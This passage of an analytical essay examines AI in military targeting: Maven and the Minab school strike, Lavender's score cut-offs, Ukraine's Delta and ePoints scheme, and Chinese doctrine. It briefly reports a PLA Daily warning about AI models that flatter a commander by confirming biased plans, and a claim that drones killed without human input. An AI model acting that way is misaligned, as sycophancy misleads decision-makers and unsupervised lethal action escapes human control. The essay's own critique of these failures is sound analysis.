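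But AI may have helped turn the wrong record into a strike. If Maven raised the first day's total tenfold, as CSIS estimates, the same staff would have had ten times as long for each target without it. The extra time might not have saved the school, because a naval base so close to the Strait of Hormuz would also rank high on a shorter list, and reviewers had already missed the change before.

The better evidence is about what staff believed the software did. If they expected Maven to flag stale data, they had less reason to look for it themselves. Missing stale data for that reason is an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not measure. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that the usual tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure and in a hierarchy. An accuracy score for Maven's detections would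 not have shown that officers wrongly believed it checked for stale data.

So the reply is right about where the mistake began, but it is probably wrong if it means that AI made no difference. How much difference AI made depends on whether the people who handled this target were among those who trusted Maven to catch old data, and nobody has made that public.

### The list of places not to strike

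The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques. These lists could provide the independent check that was missing, because the people who compile them look for civilian sites instead of military ones. If the Minab school had been on such a list, the list would have contradicted the targeting record and given a reviewer a reason to stop.

Wes Bryant worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created in late 2022 at Congress's direction. He told AP that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended its work updating these lists. The center shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026). The Intercept's sources also say that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

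A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The timing supports only part of this, because the problem predated both. Bryant himself said the list was well known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon, and the school had been missing from the information target developers used for years before Hegseth arrived. But the cuts removed people whose job was to fix such gaps, a year before the war.

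### New checks and an old database

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio. They were probably speaking at the hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, where Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other witnesses testified.

A bill introduced in July by two Democrats and a Republican would address part of that concern by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This might have changed little at Minab. If human analysts put the school on the list, it may not have counted as AI-generated. Even if it did, a commander could have verified it against MIDB, a non-AI source that was wrong. A better rule would require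 a different and more recent source, whether or not software produced it.

Central Command has changed its procedures in roughly that direction. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

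The public information is the most valuable of these additions, because it gives the software something to compare with the military's own records. An AI model that checks only the old file would repeat the reviewers' mistake. With outside data, the workload also looks manageable. Suppose ten of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites. If the software flags nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, analysts will have about 59 cases to examine. At half an hour each, that would take about 30 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list.

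Those flags will help only if someone has to resolve them before the strike. Commanders bypassed the earlier alerts, and it is unclear whether they can bypass the new ones. Central Command could require a named officer to clear each flag with fresh evidence and record its source.

Senator Kaine's office (2026) has asked the Pentagon what formal procedures let analysts report concerns about a target, and how the target is reviewed afterwards. The changes to Maven only partly address this, because Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst uses Maven to establish that a building is now a school, someone must still change the official record, or the next planner may again find the naval base listed there.

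## Israel's Gospel and Lavender: decisions made by setting thresholds

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two systems called Gospel and Lavender to help find targets in the Gaza Strip. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures. Lavender holds data on people, and Israeli intelligence officers say it scored them by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Minab strike began with one wrong record about one building, whereas scoring a whole population produces hundreds or thousands of wrong entries, depending on the cut-off that somebody chose.

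### What the IDF confirms about Gospel

The IDF first used Gospel in an operation in 2021, according to its own account of its data tools (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026). The system combines large data sets and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. Under IDF rules, the analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target.

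Earlier official statements emphasized speed more. In November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson said that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 "the machine" produced 100 in a day. He was describing a targeting division with hundreds of staff, so "the machine" may have included them. The military also said that Gospel reduced civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) considered this unproven.

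The magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run together, interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said Gospel's suggestions included the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups in Gaza. One who had worked in the targeting division said staff followed a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt judged by how many targets they produced. The IDF reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, about 430 a day. In the 2014 war, it struck at most 6,231 in 51 days, about 120 a day. Officers from that time said the air force had run out of targets worth hitting.

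Someone also has to set a threshold for how much military use makes a tower block a target. An officer who served in earlier campaigns told +972 Magazine that superiors had asked for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas. Another said that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it. The half-floor rule would therefore make many towers eligible. The IDF replied that it attacks only military targets and that Hamas fights from civilian buildings. In the first five days of the war, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were "power targets", a category that officers said covered tower blocks and public buildings. Software helps to find such buildings, but the IDF could have adopted a policy of hitting them without it.

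### What officers say about Lavender

The main account of Lavender comes from six intelligence officers interviewed for *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024). They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that Israel has also compared Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet.

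Whether Lavender counts as AI matters less than this dispute suggests. If staff sort a spreadsheet by likelihood and treat the first 37,000 rows as suspects, they have set a cut-off, just as they would with a neural network. The IDF's more important claim is that its rules forbid targeting someone only because they appear in Lavender, but the officers say this happened.

Both accounts could be true, because the IDF mostly describes its procedures and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, finds that the evidence suggests the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully check the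 claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

More testimony appeared in September 2026 in the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The film is only partly independent of the earlier reports, because Abraham also wrote those and had already published some of the interviews. In a detailed rebuttal, the IDF again denied letting AI select targets, according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

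The IDF also said that some of the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*). Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This objection has some force against claims about what senior commanders authorised, which an intelligence officer may have heard from someone else, but it is much weaker against officers' accounts of how they did their own work.

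### How a score becomes a list

The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about the paper, they describe Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. Their description relies on journalists' reports, and the IDF's denial applies to it.

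The software starts with data on a small number of people the military has confirmed as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, a group that includes both civilians and unidentified militants. The software searches phone locations, payments, family ties and other records for patterns that distinguish the confirmed militants. It then scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble those militants.

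A civilian can resemble a militant for innocent reasons. Someone who repairs phones for a Hamas unit may call the same numbers and visit the same streets as its members. The method also makes errors hard to count, because the training data include no confirmed civilians to test the scores on. Errors in the input data add to these problems. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, discusses false matches in facial recognition, which Israeli forces have used at checkpoints and which may feed into Lavender.

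A score of 73 has no effect until someone decides that people who score 73 or more go on the list. An engineer can estimate how many fighters and civilians each cut-off would include, but data can't determine how many civilians it is acceptable to list in order to find one more fighter. That is a commander's judgement about military need and civilian life, and setting a cut-off applies the same judgement to everyone who is scored.

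Demand for targets tends to push a cut-off down. When a leader demands more names than a strict cut-off can supply, staff have to find new evidence or accept lower scores, and lowering the cut-off is far quicker. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. Ben Daniel (2026) recounts this exchange in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, citing the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The exchange does not show that anyone changed a setting in Lavender as a result.

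### Two cut-offs in an invented population

Suppose 100,000 people live in an area and 5% of them are fighters, so there are 5,000 fighters and 95,000 civilians. The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for Lavender.

| | Cut-off at 90 | Cut-off at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters who go on the list | 60% | 90% |
| Share of civilians who go on the list | 0.4% | 4% |
| Fighters listed | 3,000 | 4,500 |
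| Civilians listed | 380 | 3,800 |
| Total names | 3,380 | 8,300 |
| Civilians as a share of the list | 11% | 46% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 adds 1,500 fighters and 3,420 civilians to the list, so about seven in ten of the new names belong to civilians. A commander who sees only that the list now covers 90% of the fighters, up from 60%, would think the change was a clear improvement.

The software can look accurate even when nearly half its list is wrong. At the lower cut-off, it still classifies 95.7% of the population correctly. But the area has 19 civilians for every fighter, so even a small error rate among civilians puts many of them on the list. Patriot crews had the same problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

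The share of civilians on the list also varies by district. Where only 2% of people are fighters, the strict cut-off would produce a list that is about 25% civilian instead of 11%. If a whole territory has a single cut-off, districts with fewer fighters will therefore have more civilians at risk of a mistaken strike for each fighter found.

### Twenty seconds a name

One of the officers who spoke to Abraham said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people who had only a loose connection to a militant group or none. The IDF says that analysts must independently verify every target, and that an operational commander decides whether to strike after also considering legal and humanitarian advice.

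The 10% figure most naturally means that one in ten of the people on the list was marked in error, or about 3,700 out of 37,000. It would be far worse if the system marked one in ten civilians. In the invented population, the list would then include 9,500 civilians, although the area has only 5,000 fighters. A commander who hears "90% accurate" needs to know which error rate that describes.

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in two long days. At an hour each, the same work would take 100 analysts about a month of 12-hour shifts. That is a lot of work, but the Israeli targeting division alone has hundreds of staff, and they would not have needed to check every name before the first strike.

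Checking a person's sex can catch women who were listed by mistake, but not civilian men. Suppose a fifth of the 3,800 civilians on the longer invented list are women, and the reviewers remove all 760 of them. The list would still contain 3,040 civilians, or 40% of the remaining names. Raising the cut-off back to 90 would have removed 3,420 civilians. In this example, whoever sets the cut-off can protect more than four times as many civilians as all the reviewers together, although the reviewers approve the strikes.

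The IDF argues that its tools reduce errors by giving analysts better access to up-to-date intelligence. That is plausible for an analyst who uses Lavender to find documents and then reads them. A rushed analyst without the tool might also be wrong more than one time in ten. But the IDF's account includes no error rate for analysts with or without these tools, and a lower error rate could still mean more deaths if the number of strikes grew faster than the rate fell.

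### Limits on civilian deaths

A second setting limited how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. According to the officers in +972 Magazine's 2023 investigation, the target file for a home gave this number in advance. Under a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5", they could strike any target if the strike was expected to kill five civilians or fewer. A security official said that in earlier campaigns a strike on a house with that rating was approved only sometimes, and only if a senior commander lived there.

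Later reports gave higher limits. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), one source told the Guardian that they were authorised to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant. The strongest evidence comes from The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, because its reporters verified the military orders with officers who knew their content. Israel Hayom (2024), an Israeli newspaper, summarises the finding as a rise in the limit from between zero and five civilians per strike to up to 20. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved strikes that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians.

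The IDF (2025) replied that claims about its conduct in those weeks were often inaccurate or lacked context, and stressed the urgency of stopping the invasion. It says its procedures require a separate assessment of every strike and do not allow approval by category. In its rebuttal of *NAZA*, it denied ever authorising a strike that could kill 500 civilians. Zlochin sees the casualty estimates as a safeguard meant to keep deaths down. They can be, if officers still ask whether each strike below the limit is worth the expected deaths. The officer who described "Collateral Damage 5" understood it as permission to strike everything below the limit.

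The military also removed a limit on the total number of civilians that its strikes could endanger in a day, according to The New York Times. If the daily limit is 100 and each strike endangers 20 people, someone has to decide whether to exceed the limit before a sixth strike can go ahead. Without the limit, 50 such strikes can go ahead one by one without anyone having to decide whether to endanger 1,000 people. Ben Daniel, who calls the campaign a genocide, argues that this is how thousands of separately defensible approvals added up to mass killing. He also argues that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI, but that is harder to establish because the death toll also reflects the choice of targets, the casualty limits and the number of bombs.

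How well the limits protect civilians depends on how accurately the IDF estimates the number present. Israel Hayom reports from the same investigation that the IDF began making these estimates with statistical models of mobile phone use, in place of the more detailed surveillance of earlier campaigns. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a related tool for monitoring evacuation and questions whether its cell-tower data are accurate enough for military decisions. Suppose that 40 people normally live in a building and phone data suggest that three quarters of the neighbourhood has left. The estimate is ten, which is under a limit of 20. If the families stayed but could not charge their phones, officers who keep to the limit can still approve a strike that endangers 40 people.

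### What a reasonable commander must do

Under the law of war, commanders are judged by what they could have known at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The IDF applies a similar rule, under which commanders assess a strike by all the information available beforehand, not by its results. This protects a commander whose careful decision turns out badly, but gives little protection to one who could easily have learned a target list's error rate and did not ask.

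Before relying on a cut-off, a reasonable commander would want a recent test of what share of the listed people are civilians, using cases that analysts have settled from other evidence. The result holds only for the cut-off, area and data tested. If analysts find that 11% of the people listed at a cut-off of 90 are civilians, and someone then lowers the cut-off to 70, the commander no longer knows the error rate and needs a new test.

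Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that Israel has not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. A list that is 46% civilian leaves doubt about each person on it. Lawyers could disagree about whether 11% does, especially in a war against fighters without uniforms, where human analysts make mistakes too. But the duty to take feasible precautions applies at any error rate. If another hour with the intelligence file would probably show whether someone is a fighter, and the attack can wait that long, the commander should have an analyst do the extra work.

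Many of the alleged strikes could probably have waited. The officers told +972 that the army preferred to attack suspected militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there. An automated system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked them and helped time the bombing for after they entered the house. The fighting on the border in October 2023 was urgent, as the IDF says, but urgency is a weaker reason to skip checks on a suspected junior member asleep at home. The IDF can reply that members of an armed group are lawful targets wherever they are, and that a suspect who leaves the house may be hard to find again. That justifies attacking a confirmed member, but the army still needs the check to confirm membership.

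A commander also has to allow for error when weighing military advantage against civilian deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the army strikes 100 homes and expects to kill ten civilians in each, besides the suspect. If 10% of the suspects are not fighters and 20% are out at the time, the strikes kill about 72 fighters and 1,008 civilians. That is 14 civilians for each fighter, instead of the ten expected from the files. The military advantage of killing each suspect may also be small. The source who spoke of a limit of 15 to 20 said that expensive bombs should not be wasted on "unimportant people". If a suspect is not worth an expensive bomb, it is hard to argue that killing them justifies 15 civilian deaths.

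Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. The case for this is strong if the officers' account is right, because commanders knew the error rate and still let staff approve strikes after a check that could not find most of the errors. A known error rate alone does not make a system unlawful, since every way of identifying fighters has one. The conclusion would be different if, as the IDF says, analysts independently verified each name.

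Ben Daniel objects that the law applies to attacks one at a time and so does not address what happens when an army produces targets by the thousand. But the Protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which could include an officer who sets a cut-off for thousands of attacks. To judge that officer, an investigator would need to know what the cut-off was on each date, who approved it, and which test results that person had seen.

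## Ukraine and China: does AI push decisions down or up?

A cut-off like the one reported for Lavender lets a few officers shape thousands of strikes without approving any of them. It is less clear whether AI in general moves decisions towards headquarters or away from it. That probably depends on how an army was run before it adopted AI. Ukraine's drone units use AI in a force that is trying to shed Soviet habits of central control. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which the Communist Party controls closely from the top, is preparing to use AI.

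### Two habits of command

Under mission command, a superior tells subordinates what they must achieve and why, and lets them decide how. A brigade commander might tell a battalion to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dawn. Under detailed command, the same commander would say where to put each gun and when to fire it. Detailed command makes it easier to coordinate many units and ration scarce weapons, but it works badly when the radio fails or the enemy crosses somewhere unexpected, because the battalion has no authority to change its orders.

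*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to the nineteenth-century Prussian reforms, when armies began to move too far and too fast for one general to direct. Technology may have helped to create the practice, but it might also end it. The article quotes a prediction from the 1990s that mission command would die with the last company commander who had no digital equipment. It also criticises NATO's definition, "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", because even the Russian army leaves execution to lower units. Mission command differs because the lower unit also chooses the method.

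Ukraine began moving towards mission command after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Many observers credited this shift for the army's agility in 2022. But the change is incomplete. In 2024 the Kyiv Independent reported complaints about *radianshchyna*, or Soviet-style culture, including "suicidal" orders passed down the chain of command.

### What a drone crew sees in Delta

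Delta is Ukraine's battle-management system, which soldiers open in a web browser on a phone, tablet or computer. Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command* lists Delta's main parts as a live map, a secure chat, a video platform called Vezha, a tool for assigning targets, and Mission Control, which manages drone missions.

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American group that assists Ukraine, describes what an operator sees and does in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The operator picks about thirty live videos from a larger pool that includes those of neighbouring crews. Software called Avengers scans the connected videos and flags a probable vehicle. A person checks the flag, labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, and publishes it on the shared map with its coordinates, the time, an image and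 the name of whoever reported it. A nearby strike crew can ask that person by chat whether the vehicle has moved. If the local commander has delegated the authority to fire, the crew can attack without asking a higher headquarters.

In the US process that Andreasen compares with this, a report goes up to an intelligence section and a headquarters before an order comes back down. If there are five handovers of three minutes each, a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour will have driven 7.5 kilometres by the time the order arrives. Maven also combines many sources of data, but Andreasen found it less useful to small units.

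Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. A person has to notice the remaining 30%. Wrong labels also spread to every user at once, but a crew that doubts an entry can use the chat to question the person who made it, a check that the reviewers of the Minab school strike lacked.

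Andreasen reports that a Ukrainian group the size of a platoon stopped an American armoured brigade in an exercise in Germany. He credits the shared picture and the delegated authority, but the Ukrainians also had long experience of drone warfare, so the exercise cannot show how much Delta contributed. Andreasen also wants the US Army to buy Delta.

The crews also send information upwards. Since early 2026 they have entered each drone's type, launch site, route and task in Mission Control, which replaced spreadsheets that took busy units several hours to fill in. The results appear within minutes at every level from the battalion to the General Staff and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, according to the ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Myronenko told Livingstone (2026) that commanders can now see which crews,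 drones and tactics are effective (*Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*).

### Points set in Kyiv

Data from Mission Control also flow automatically into ePoints, a scheme that rewards units for confirmed hits. Crews submit videos of their strikes and earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or disable and each weapon or vehicle they destroy (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online government market, in addition to what the army supplies centrally.

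The Ukrainian government sets how many points drone crews earn for each type of target, so it can change what they hunt without giving an order. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* reports that the government doubled the reward for killing an infantryman from 6 to 12 points. It later made a drone operator worth twice as many points as an ordinary infantryman, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*.

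Suppose a crew has one drone left and can see an infantryman and a lorry. It has a 40% chance of hitting the man and a 20% chance of hitting the lorry, which is worth 20 points (an invented figure). Attacking the lorry would earn 4 points on average. When an infantryman was worth 6 points, attacking him would have earned an average of 2.4, so the crew would have chosen the lorry. Now that he is worth 12, attacking him would earn 4.8, so the crew would choose him. The crew still makes the choice, but somebody in Kyiv has changed which target it picks by raising the points for infantry.

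By April 2026 about 95% of drone units had joined the scheme, and it had delivered 181,000 items that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). The ministry has extended it to artillery, reconnaissance, snipers and army aviation. Crews have a strong reason to follow the prices. In a press report reposted by Low (2026), one participant calls the equipment "a lifeline".

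Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as defence minister but had left the post by September, told the Kyiv Independent that raising the reward for enemy personnel had "paid off". He said Ukrainian forces killed or seriously wounded more than 35,300 Russian soldiers in March 2026. The monthly number of confirmed hits kept rising after March and reached 200,218 in June, almost double January's 105,798, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Better weather, more drones and more Russian attacks could all have contributed to the rise, and the ministry has not published a comparison that separates their effects from that of the rewards.

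A price list also rewards only what a camera can confirm. A crew that watches a house for two days to find out whether it is a headquarters may earn less than one that kills two soldiers outside it. Body counts distorted American operations in the Vietnam War in a similar way. Ukraine's video evidence makes it harder to invent kills, but does not show whether the confirmed kills were the important ones. Commanders can still order a crew to do something that earns nothing. Units in quiet sectors may also fall behind because they have fewer chances to earn equipment, though the central supplies reduce this risk.

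### The last 500 metres

In June, Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* that pilots still fly most drones. AI most often helps at the end of the flight, where jamming is worst. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and locks on, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way.

DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) describes a module that takes over for the final 500 metres. Its maker, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, says it multiplies the success rate by two to five and adds 10–20% to the price of a drone. Even with the least favourable of those figures, the module would lower the cost of each hit. If one drone in five hit without it and two in five hit with it, each hit would cost as much as three ordinary drones instead of five.

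Andreasen found, however, that experienced pilots often prefer to fly the final attack by hand because they hit more often that way. They can adjust the aim point and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong object. The company's figures and his observation can both be right if the module helps most when the pilot is a novice or the video link is failing.

If a pilot chooses a target 500 metres away, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour hits it 18 seconds later, which is less than the flight time of many artillery shells. Terminal guidance takes over the flying but leaves the choice of target with the pilot. That choice may still be poor. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* notes that operators report having more engagements than they can meaningfully review.

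A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claims that around mid-2024 ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, then searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human input. Kyiv has not confirmed this. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Ukraine officially fields no such weapon and prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. That ban seems to conflict with the use of guidance modules that steer the final approach, unless it covers only the decision to strike.

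Developers and officials give practical reasons for keeping a person in that decision. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee says that software has classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. The mistake killed nobody, but it convinced those involved that they could not delegate the decision to a machine. The interviewee calls human control a safety measure more than an ethical one. A safety objection gets weaker as the software improves, unlike a moral objection to machines choosing whom to kill.

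Scale is another obstacle. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, said in 2025 that full autonomy was already feasible in individual demonstrations but that mass deployment was "nowhere in sight". He is more optimistic about drones that intercept other drones, where a mistake is less likely to kill a person. He says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that thousands of automated interceptors could be in place by the end of 2026.

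The trend is still towards more automation. The government gives extra rewards for drones whose software recommends targets and controls the last moments of flight, so the points scheme increases the use of AI as well as directing it. A soldier told Radio Svoboda that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot cannot see at all. In that case, the pilot approves the software's target without being able to check it visually. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expects that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027 and that he has publicly warned of this.

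### China's plans for "intelligentized" war

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave armed forces engines and armour, and "informatization" connected them through digital networks. "Intelligentization" is meant to put AI into every part of an operation, from sensing and planning to weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. By November 2026, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), an article in the military's official newspaper, was calling the study of how AI strengthens each step of an operation the key to gaining an advantage.

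The PLA is drawn to AI partly because its leaders doubt their own officers. For a decade they have complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. China has also not fought a major war since 1979. Chinese writers call the resulting complacency "peace disease", which is also the title of a study of the PLA's readiness (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026). The PLA could use AI to help junior officers make better decisions, or to let headquarters decide for them.

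In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on the best-known experiment, in which researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University built an AI commander. It takes the place of the supreme commander in large computer war games, because real senior commanders have no time to play hundreds of them. It assesses threats, makes plans and changes them without human help. The researchers gave it the temperament of an experienced, calm strategist, which they can adjust, and limited its memory so that it forgets some of what it has learned, as a person would. It was confined to the laboratory and had no authority over real forces.

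The experiment shows that Chinese researchers are willing to automate the highest command post in a game. It does not show that the software decides well, since the report gave no results against experienced human commanders. It also does not show that the PLA intends to hand real command to software. But the design fits a centralised army, in which one person at the top makes the decisions on which the whole operation depends.

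Two articles in *China Military Science*, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised in August 2026, describe what senior military academics hope for. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants the PLA to collect vast amounts of combat data and display the situation in real time. Algorithms would produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions as events unfold. The other article puts more emphasis on people and machines deciding together, with software that helps commanders process information and draft plans.

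Procurement records give a more practical picture of language models in the PLA. Two US House committees studied these records for a November 2026 report, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises.

| Date of notice | What the PLA sought |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models, to run and adapt on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system, able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
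| July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" |

These notices record what the military wanted to buy, not what it received or whether any staff has planned an operation with a language model. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Still, the models have one clear advantage for secret work, because their makers publish the weights and the PLA can run them on its own closed networks. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports that Chinese military researchers have also used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI systems for defence.

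### What Chinese military writers fear

PLA Daily has long said that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the newspaper can maintain that position. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, who heads both the armed forces and the party, called for more military use of autonomous technology and AI.

In June, PLA Daily also warned of the "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to match a user's biases, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). The danger is probably greater in a centralised force, where subordinates who fear their general may already hide bad news. If the general then asks a language model whether a landing plan is sound, and his wording shows that he likes it, the model may also agree with him, and he may mistake this for independent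 confirmation. A model could also reinforce the biases of ten battalion commanders who consult it separately, but they would at least start from different opinions.

China's military press studies Maven for similar reasons. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 PLA Daily article by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin on China Military Online, describes Maven as a permanent part of American joint command. It praises the system for breaking down barriers between the services' data and linking sensors to weapons. Citing foreign media, the article says that Maven screened more than 1,000 key targets in the Iran campaign and cut the time from detection to strike to minutes.

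Zhang and Li then list its weaknesses. Jamming, city buildings and camouflage reduce its accuracy and raise the risk of misjudgement. Storing secret data in one place creates a security risk. In intense fighting, the volume of output may overload commanders and make their decisions less efficient. Allies' data laws also make it hard to share intelligence. Several of these points read like ways to attack the system, and they would apply equally to the unified real-time picture that Zhu wants for the PLA. Although Chinese state television had reported on the investigation into the Minab school, the article does not mention the case, which is the best-documented failure of people using Maven and happened without any enemy deception.

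### Johnson's argument about small decisions

Many armed forces treat tactical uses of AI as the safe place to start, because a single engagement seems to put less at stake than a national decision. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) argues that tactical uses will not stay separate from national decisions. It starts from Boyd's emphasis on orientation, or making sense of a situation. Machine learning predicts from past cases, but war keeps producing situations without precedent, against an enemy who changes the rules. Predictions are therefore weakest in unfamiliar situations, when a commander most needs them.

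In principle, people can supply the judgement that the machine lacks, but Johnson expects this division of labour to blur, because tired people under pressure defer to software and rivalry between states rewards speed. Tactical decisions also have political consequences. A mistaken strike by one crew can bring another country into a war before any national leader has heard of it. Restricting AI to tactical tasks therefore does not keep its effects tactical, and human judgement becomes more important at every level of command.

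He supports this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. Complex systems produce local surprises, which people on the spot handle best, while tightly coupled systems, in which one failure quickly causes the next, need fast central control. A network of sensors, algorithms and weapons can be both complex and tightly coupled, so neither local nor central control is safe.

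But small decisions had large effects before AI. The Vincennes crew killed 290 civilians by misreading correct data. Johnson's argument is about AI only if the software makes such errors more frequent, larger or harder to stop. Shared software can do this by causing many crews to make the same error at once. If 500 drone crews each make one serious mistake a year, their army has one or two a day, in different places and for different reasons. If an update causes the software to mark ambulances as troop carriers, dozens of crews may make the same mistake in one afternoon, which would look like deliberate policy to a foreign government.

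Johnson's case is weaker against some tactical uses than others, because the political risk depends on which function the machine performs as well as on the level of command. Guidance over the last 500 metres adds little risk if a pilot has properly identified the target. Software that finds or prioritises targets adds much more, even when a human flies the drone all the way.

The greater importance of human judgement also does not mean that people will judge well. The Minab target, for example, passed several human reviews. Johnson was writing in 2022 about narrow systems with fixed goals. A language model can now take a commander's intent in ordinary words and revise a plan when the situation changes. This weakens his picture of rigid algorithms, but language models still have no data on wars that have never happened.

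### Whether a full picture tempts generals to interfere

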